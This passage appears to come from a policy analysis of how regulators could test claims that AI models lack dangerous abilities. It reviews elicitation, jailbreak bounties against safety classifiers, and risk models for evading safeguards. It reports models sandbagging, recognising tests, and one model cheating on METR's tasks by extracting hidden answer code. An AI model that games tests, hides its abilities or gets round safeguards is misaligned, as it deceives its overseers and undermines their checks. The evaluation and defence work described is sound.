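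By construction, about one model in 50 lies above the boundary, so among 100 new models the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues chose not to use the maximum because the highest score in a group tends to rise with the number of models in it, even if models in general are no better, and because a single freak result can determine it. In their example, a modified 1-billion-parameter model scored 83 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36. They did not investigate the cause, but suspect that such isolated spikes can come from training on the test questions. A planner is right to ignore such a result, but a regulator can do so only after finding that it is spurious, because an inability claim is false if even one way of adapting the model works.

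Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on mathematics over the roughly four years their data cover, and from 15 to 52 per cent on a test of broad professional knowledge. Data from the first year would have supported a developer's declaration that no model of that size would solve hard mathematics problems, but the declaration would have been wrong.

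Part of the reason is that models are trained further after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that freshly pretrained models already score close to the boundary on knowledge tests but fall well short of it on mathematics and instruction-following, where further training makes up the difference. A correct forecast for the pretrained model can therefore be far too low for the model people use. The bound also has to allow for gains from tools and from computation used at run time, including repeated attempts at the attack.

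### The record of expert forecasts

A regulator might ask people for forecasts where curves fail. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of prediction, questions about AI. Its 2025 review of the questions settled by then included four on AI progress: scores on three benchmarks, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, the experts had assigned the actual outcomes a probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. For the gold medal, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

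Four outcomes are a small sample, and they are related, since one unexpectedly good method can improve all of them. Events with a probability of 2.3 per cent do sometimes happen. But both groups predicted too little progress, and that kind of error can lead a regulator to accept a bound that a system will exceed. Suppose a regulator accepted such claims only when forecasters put the chance of a breach below 5 per cent. It would have accepted the claim "no AI system will reach gold-medal standard by mid-2025" on the superforecasters' advice and rejected it on the experts'. Nobody knew in 2022 which group to rely on. The questions also concerned the best system anywhere, and a forecast about one planned model would need details of its data and training that outsiders seldom have.

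### Limits on compute and priorities for testing

Prediction is more useful for setting a limit on compute than a limit on ability. A regulator could estimate the amount of compute at which the capability boundary reaches the declared bound and set the limit well below it. If that amount is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenfold margin puts the limit at 10²⁴. The margin shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given score falls by two-thirds each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years, so the regulator has to refit the boundary regularly and lower the limit. For some abilities, there may be little relationship between compute and scores to fit. Zhang and colleagues found that, on public leaderboards of frontier models, science scores rose clearly with compute but mathematics scores showed no relation to it.

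A regulator could also approve training in stages. The developer trains a model with, say, ten times the compute of the last one it tested, checks the forecast against the result, and only then gets permission for the next stage. Each forecast then extrapolates over a limited increase in compute, and the developer gradually builds the record of one-sided errors that a bound requires. This takes more time and extra training runs, and it does not settle the whole question in advance.

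Forecasts can also help testers decide what to test first, which requires no guarantee. Testers never have time for everything, so even a rough forecast can help. A forecast of somewhere between 4.6 and 33 per cent for the network attack is useless as a bound, but it is a good reason to prepare the simulated office network and hire skilled people to run it before training finishes.

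## Testing for capabilities a model has not shown

Once a model exists, testers can run it instead of forecasting what it will do. One completed attack would refute the inability claim in the network example, but a failed attack would show only a lower bound on what the model can do, because the model might do more under conditions nobody tried.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. A tester checking whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt.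 Claiming that a model is unable to do something goes further than saying it doesn't possess the capability in this sense, because the claim also covers what the model could do with better tools or further training.

A model can fail a task it is able to do if the harness handicaps it, if the testers allow it too little computation, or if it holds back. Testers can fix the first two problems by improving the harness and allowing more computation, but to test a model that holds back, they need methods that don't depend on its cooperation.

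### Gains from tools and prompts

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much a model's capabilities can be improved after its initial training. They reviewed tools, prompting methods, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on better data. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each one into a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

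Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better on mathematics and factual questions than GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1 per cent of the compute used in its original training.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often narrow. For example, training a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of that skill as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but did not improve its results on many other language tests. Developers now use most of these techniques routinely, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They still matter for limits on training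 compute, because one technique with a gain of 20 on a dangerous task would exceed a tenfold margin by a factor of two.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent example of a harness holding a model back is the poor performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation published without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

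This is a developer's account of its own product, but the benchmark's owner found a similar effect in OpenAI's next flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, published on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

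| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. The first run cost about $26,000 and the second about $19,000, so the improvement didn't come from spending more. A tester who had only the Standard harness and kept raising the effort would have seen the last three scores rise slowly from 55 to 63 per cent, and might reasonably have guessed that the model's limit was around 70.

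ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness lets readers compare models from different companies through the same simple interface, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for a bound claim. If OpenAI had declared that Astra could not exceed 90 per cent on these games under any harness, the Standard results would have supported a false claim.

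OpenAI found the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol because the low score puzzled it. A developer that hopes to show its model can't attack a network has less reason to question a low score and look for a bad setting. This is an argument for having someone else do the elicitation, preferably someone who benefits if the model succeeds.

### How much computation a test allows

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs a simulation much like the one in the network example. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced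 in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* soon reported that a version of Mythos Preview saved later in training had finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

Ten attempts each are too few to show that the later checkpoint was better at this attack. If the two checkpoints were equally able and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the later one would get six or more of those successes by chance almost one time in five. But the later checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one can't assume that the test result applies to the released model.

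These results depended on a large token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would therefore have recorded no completed attacks, even by the checkpoint that finished more than half its attempts with a cap of 100 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Using the extra tokens required no technical skill from the person running the model.

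AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve instead of a single score. Testers run the model at several token budgets and plot its success rate at each. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. These are often the tasks that a declared bound concerns. AISI estimated that one recent model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on cyber tasks that take a person about 40 minutes when it has 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about four hours when it has 50 million.

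More computation doesn't help everywhere. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying a password. An agent can do this in the network attack, so a regulator could treat a curve that is still rising there as inconclusive and ask for a larger test. A flat curve would be better evidence, though only for the harness that produced it, as Astra's results with the Standard harness show.

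Where a model fails can matter as much as how often. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the simulation made up of ordinary office computers and nobody had yet seen it try the industrial part. In the network example, testers could avoid this problem by also starting the model at later steps, with the earlier ones already completed.

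A completed attack also has limits as evidence. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Mythos Preview's success refutes the claim that it can't complete that simulation, but AISI did not conclude that the model could break into a well-defended company.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Testers can't tell how much of an ordinary model's ability they have failed to bring out, because they don't know its true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A model's score with the password is its true ability. Testers then try to raise the score without using the password, and the share of the hidden ability they recover measures how good their method is. Suppose a model scores 10 per cent without the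 password and 50 per cent with it. A method that raises the score without the password to 42 per cent has recovered 32 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 80 per cent.

Most of the locked models had about seven billion parameters, and the tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code and multiple-choice questions. Training on a single good example answer often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each example contains much less information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

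The results were worse without good examples. In one experiment, locked models trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed it but often remained far below their true ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic had trained Claude 3 on examples from an earlier version of Claude. They also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task and training rewards correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did poorly in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never got an answer right, which left very few correct answers to reward.

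In the network example, testers could train the model on the log of a successful attack by a human expert, which is close to the favourable case. The method becomes less reliable as models overtake the people testing them. If no expert can complete a task, testers have no good example to train the model on, and if the model never succeeds by itself, they have nothing to reward. This problem is most likely to affect inability claims about the most capable models.

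Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a password is a simple, artificial lock, and that an ability hidden for some other reason may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The experiments also test only whether training recovers what some prompt could have shown, not what new tools would add. Hofstätter and colleagues later compared elicitation techniques on locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Che, Casper and colleagues cite that work as related to their own approach in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025).

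Testers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), prompting did not reliably restore the full performance of sandbagging models. Further training consistently did, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement after training is poor evidence that a model was holding back. But if a model can complete the attack after modest training, that refutes a claim of inability, whatever caused the earlier failures.

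### Changing the model to estimate a ceiling

Testing a model only with prompts gives a lower bound on the worst it can do. Che and colleagues also alter the model's weights or internal activity, which they call *model tampering*. This is a more severe test than most users could apply, much as engineers often test a structure under more load than they expect it to carry. If the model still does not show a capability, that is some evidence that no prompt would have elicited it either.

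They tried this on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from which they had attempted to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Eight removal methods, each sampled at eight points in training, plus one public model made 65 versions. The researchers used five attacks based on prompts and six based on tampering, and scored the results with a multiple-choice test. These are the results for three of the removal methods:

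| Removal method | Before any attack | After the best prompt-based attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

The original model scored 70 per cent. When tested only with prompts, the rerouted model did little better than guessing, but brief further training brought most of the knowledge back. Someone who had used only prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The researchers used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, so this severe test needed little data or computation.

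The researchers tested whether tampering could give a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve by comparing the better of two kinds of further training with the best of the five prompt-based attacks. Training did at least as well on 64 of the 65 versions. They then compared it with a private attack from AISI that most of them had no access to, which is a fairer test because it stands in for a technique nobody has thought of yet. Training did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

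Five exceptions in 65 is about one in 13, which is too many to treat the result as a strict upper bound. The 65 versions are also closely related, since all come from the same model and most are snapshots of the same few training runs. It isn't known whether the pattern holds for much larger models, or for an ability like attacking a network, which takes hundreds of actions rather than one answer. The method also requires access to the weights, which developers of closed models seldom give to outsiders. Still, it is one of the few tests that tend to err by overstating what a model can do, which is the safer error for a regulator worried about false clearance.

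Training can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knew. Researchers know that a locked model had the ability beforehand, but they often can't tell with an ordinary model. A developer who claims that a model lacks an ability should therefore state how much further training the claim covers. If the developer of the network model declares that it would still fail after training on 100 examples, an attack it completes after 50 refutes the claim, but one it completes only after 100,000 does not.

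### Models that recognise tests

Testers also have to consider whether a model treats a test differently from real use. Some models can at least tell the two apart. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, when shown transcripts of alignment tests, correctly identified them as tests and often recognised their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model ranked the pair correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

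A classifier's success shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Test prompts may be written in a different style, which a model could register without concluding that it is being tested. The research reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is mixed. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

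A model's ability to recognise a test weakens claims about its behaviour more than claims about its inability. A test of whether the network model refuses to attack a company is only informative if the model acts as it would with a real customer. A test of ability can work even if the model recognises it, as long as the model does its best, and a tester can use training to push it towards that. It may also be possible to correct for recognition directly. Hua and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. But they knew what difference they had trained into it, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

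### When a success does not show ability

A high score can mislead too, if the model passed without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On its software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

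| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, the attempt does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting such attempts as failures may make the estimate too low, and counting them as successes may make it far too high. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If a developer had declared that Sol's horizon was below 24 hours, the first estimate would seem to support the claim and the others would contradict it.

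METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is sensible, but it means the conclusion rests partly on a forecast and on the developer's own figures. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post, but said the review had not changed its conclusions. It warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

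One safeguard is to read transcripts of what the model did. AISI reviews them by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has gone unnoticed in those results. Reading transcripts can also expose failures that the test itself caused. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that agent tests depend on many pieces of software, which leaves a lot of room for bugs. If someone had mistyped a password when building the simulated office network, every model would fail at that step, and the pass rate alone would look like strong evidence of inability.

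### A null result in the laboratory

Some bounds concern what people can do with a model's help, such as a developer's claim that its model doesn't meaningfully increase a beginner's chance of carrying out dangerous laboratory work. The most direct test of such a claim is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

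Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had too few successes to show that AI gave no help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. A trial of this size would probably have missed a true doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

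In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent *credible interval*, the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model and its prior are right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at least somewhat was about 85 per cent. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked.

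The trial's credible interval supports a declared bound that AI no more than triples a beginner's chance of success on a typical task, but it does not settle whether AI no more than doubles that chance. The results apply only to the models and users tested. Those users had four hours of training in how to use AI and often struggled to get accurate answers about molecular cloning. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. As of late 2026, it is unconfirmed whether anyone has repeated the trial with newer models.

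### Setting a margin from measured gaps

Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a *safety buffer* for future improvements by starting protective measures at a level of ability below the one thought to be dangerous. They didn't say how large the buffer should be, but a regulator could base its size on earlier models. For each one, the regulator would record the score that testers reported before release and the best score anyone reached later under conditions the claim covers. It would then add the largest difference between the two to the new model's score, and accept the claim only if the total stayed below the declared bound.

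The results on ARC-AGI-3 show how this could go wrong. In July 2026, better settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 percentage points. A regulator who added 25 points to Astra's 62.7 per cent would have set a ceiling of 87.7 per cent and accepted a declared bound of 90 per cent, but Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the other harness. Multiplying by Sol's nearly threefold gain instead would have put Astra's ceiling far above 100 per cent, so the regulator could not have accepted any bound. The comparison is rough, since it uses a single earlier model and a different set of games. But the regulator would have had to choose between adding and multiplying in advance, with little evidence to guide the choice.

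For the network attack, a margin measured in computation may be easier to justify than one measured in points. The regulator could estimate how much computation a determined attacker might use on one attempt and require the model to fail even with ten times as much. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so testers could also extrapolate somewhat beyond the budgets they can afford. The estimate has to allow for falling prices, because an attempt that costs too much when a model is released may be cheap two years later.

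Testers could also use locked models to set the margin. Before testing the real model, they could train a copy of it to hide its ability on similar tasks, then measure how much of that ability their methods recover. If they recover only four fifths, they should assume they will miss at least a fifth of the real model's ability. This measures the skill of the team doing the test, which a record of past gaps does not.

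Measured gaps are likely to be too small. The best score anyone has reached is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so the true gap may be larger than the recorded one. If nobody retested an old model, its gap is recorded as zero. Newer models also gain more from the same help. Over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A margin based on last year's models would therefore tend to be too small for this year's. Davidson and colleagues had also noticed that some techniques do nothing for small models and start to work only once models are large enough. The effect of such a technique would not appear in a record of past gaps until a model could use it.

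## Demonstration against a determined attacker

In a *worst-case demonstration*, capable people with stated resources try to break a declared bound, and their failure is the evidence that it holds. Unlike random tests, their attempts build on each other. Someone attacking the network model notices which approaches nearly worked and tries variations of those. The attempts are therefore not independent trials, and the rule of three does not apply. The result depends on the testers as much as on the model, since it shows only that these people, with this access and this much time, did not find a way to break the bound.

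### Terms of the test

A regulator who accepts such evidence has to fix the terms beforehand. Otherwise a developer can get a clean result by hiring weak testers.

| Term | What to fix | How a poor choice produces a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Outputs only, or also the weights and further training | Testers who can only write prompts miss what a short training run would bring out |
| Budget | Money for computation, tools and data | The money runs out before the longest attempts finish |
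| Expertise | Past record at breaking such systems, and knowledge of the subject | Skilled prompt writers who know little about networks overlook a promising lead |
| Duration | Hours of skilled work, and calendar time | The test ends a day before someone would have succeeded |
| Independence | Who hires and pays the testers, and who may veto their report | Testers who own shares in the developer gain if the model passes |
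| Stopping rule | When the test ends, and what happens after a repair | The developer stops while the record is clean, or reports only the last round |

Testers also need a reason to try hard. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest hiring contractors on a flat wage with a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. They also suggest a public bounty that pays other people only for success. Testers could not own shares in the developer and would get at least the money, information and access that a real attacker would have.

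### Attacking the capability or the safeguards

The access testers need depends on the developer's claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability from the argument that safeguards prevent its misuse. If the developer claims that the network model cannot complete the attack, testers should get a version without refusals or filters, and preferably the weights. If the developer concedes the ability and relies on safeguards, testers should attack the product as customers get it. Whether they get past a filter doesn't show whether the model can complete the attack. For a model with published weights, only the capability test is much use, because the safeguards can be removed.

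OpenAI ran a capability test in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar compute budget, but could not build such a model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they trained away almost all of the model's refusals without harming its other abilities. They then trained it further on biology and, separately, on 264 hacking puzzles.

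The hacking results bear directly on the network example. Wallace and colleagues tested models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and none completed any network without hints. On professional-level puzzles, the extra training improved the score by less than the margin of error. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many tries may be practical offline, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

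Training helped more in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a web browser better. The model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level.

This is fairly good evidence of inability and much better than a refusal rate. But Wallace and colleagues found that the model often failed at hacking for ordinary reasons, such as mismanaging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early. A better harness might fix some of these faults, and they acknowledge that theirs was basic. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Part of their case was that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do, which is a different claim from saying that it stays within a bound. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly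 more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

In early 2025, Anthropic reported two trials that tested safeguards instead of capability. Its *constitutional classifiers* are separate models that read a main model's prompts and answers and block forbidden content. Testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards for nearly all harmful requests in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports on a private bounty, and Anthropic's web page of the same name (2025) adds the results of a public challenge.

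| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours (mean estimate 4,720) | About 3,700 hours |
| Period | Two months | One week |
| Questions to answer | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Largest prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Feedback | One retry after grading, for most of the programme | Automatic grading |
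| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the borderline |

In the private bounty, none of 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the public challenge, nobody answered all eight questions during the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could have reported that no participant had answered all eight.

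The different terms may explain the different results. Anthropic points out that the automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a criminal would get. Chance could also explain the difference. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average and every hour is equally likely to produce one, 4,720 hours of attempts would still produce none about 28 per cent of the time.

The same calculation applies to the system's successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. At the old rate, testers would go that long without finding one about 63 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. Measures that don't depend on a complete break, such as how often and how soon testers find lesser vulnerabilities, are more informative.

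The scoring rules matter too. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty covered only universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success matters less because an amateur needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon. That is plausible for weapons, but in the network example one completed attack is enough to refute the claim. Sharma and colleagues also excluded a seemingly successful report because they traced it to a fault in the system's setup rather than in the classifiers. This is reasonable for research on classifiers, but a regulator judging a product should count the report, since an attacker would use the fault.

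The private result is also weak evidence about a product people would want to use, because the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but their paper's evidence for it comes from automated attacks. Safeguards can also differ between the ways a developer offers a model, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to report on each major one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an extreme case, in which an internal setting switched off both the blocking and the logging.

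### From hours of effort to estimated risk

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how a developer should organise such evidence. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use, including measures to keep attackers from getting access and measures to keep the other safeguards effective over time. It gathers evidence, with outsiders either running the tests or reviewing them, and plans regular reassessments because new jailbreaks appear. Finally, it explains why all this is sufficient and ideally lets third parties criticise the explanation. The document does not specify how many hours of failed attacks are enough.

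Clymer and colleagues try to answer that by converting the testers' effort into risk. Each tester produces a curve showing how many harmful requests they got answered after a given number of hours. Experts estimate the number of attempts at serious harm each year, a, and the damage from each success, D. They also estimate f(t), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t), the chance of success after t hours. The annual risk is

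R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards act by delaying the attacker. If r requests take r/Q hours with an unguarded model, and getting them past the safeguards takes E(r) hours more, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The risk that the model adds is R with the guarded model minus R with no model at all.

For example, suppose the developer concedes that the network model can help with attacks, but declares that with safeguards it adds no more than five successful attacks a year by amateurs. Suppose also that 1,000 amateurs try each year, and that the share still working after t hours is e^(−t/40). An attack takes 200 hours of work without the model, or 40 hours with the model but no safeguards, and 5 per cent of those who work the required hours succeed.

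These numbers are invented, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives real figures for the delay. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one system and over 7 hours for another released six months later. If amateurs take ten times as long, the delays are about 1.7 hours and over 70 hours.

| Situation | Hours needed | Share who persist | Successful attacks a year | Added by the model |
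|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 0.7% | 0.3 | – |
| No safeguards | 40 | 37% | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| Safeguards that take an expert 10 minutes | 41.7 | 35% | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| Safeguards that take an expert 7 hours | 110 | 6.4% | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Only the system that took experts 7 hours meets the bound. But if amateurs take three times as long as experts instead of ten times, its delay is 21 hours and the model adds about 10.5 attacks a year, twice the limit. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts but gives no multiple, so the decision depends on a number that nobody in this example has measured.

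AISI's figures are also for biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares jailbreak times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so safeguards against hacking may well be closer in strength to those of the weaker system in the table.

The estimate also assumes that each attacker must find a jailbreak alone. If someone publishes one that works, the delay almost disappears and the model adds about 18 attacks a year until the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, and they want the developer to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In one of their simulations, the safeguards suddenly stop working and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves enough time to respond. They leave faster threats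 as an open problem. The network attack is one of these, since someone with a published jailbreak could do the 40 hours of work within a week.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with very uncertain inputs, and say some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. The model is still useful because a developer who uses it must put a number on how persistent they expect attackers to be, which a regulator can then question.

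### Arguments for and against this standard

A worst-case demonstration matches the threat better than a sample of ordinary traffic because real attackers also search for faults. It also rewards people for finding faults, which a developer's own staff may prefer not to find, and those faults can lead to better defences. AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and concluded that resistance depends mainly on the work developers put into safeguards. A requirement stated in hours or dollars would reward that work.

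At least until recently, a simple pass-or-fail test would have been of little use. By the time of its December 2025 report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, so a rule that expert attackers must fail would have rejected all of them. The cost of a successful attack is a finer measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, compared four leading models under identical conditions and found that the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000. That is a strong result, but Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with up to $30,000 to spend, so even a novice could spend more than the test covered.

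The most serious objection is that a search for successful attacks has no natural end. An ordinary evaluation can stop when its estimate is precise enough, and AISI offers a tool that does this automatically. But after a month of failed attacks, the next one may still work. A regulator can only choose an amount of effort in advance and treat the result as valid for attackers who put in no more effort than that.

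Future attackers will also know more than today's testers. Earlier testers did not have the automated method that AISI introduced in February 2026, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that controls access to its model can respond with new safeguards, but one that has published the weights can't recall them. Prizes may also be too small. Sharma and colleagues paid testers as soon as they got half the detail of an unguarded answer, and say that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later offered up to $25,000, but a criminal might gain more than that from a successful attack on a company.

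Publishing a full account of a successful attack helps other attackers, but outsiders cannot check a vague one. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and did not release the modified model. A regulator could have inspectors read the full record in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

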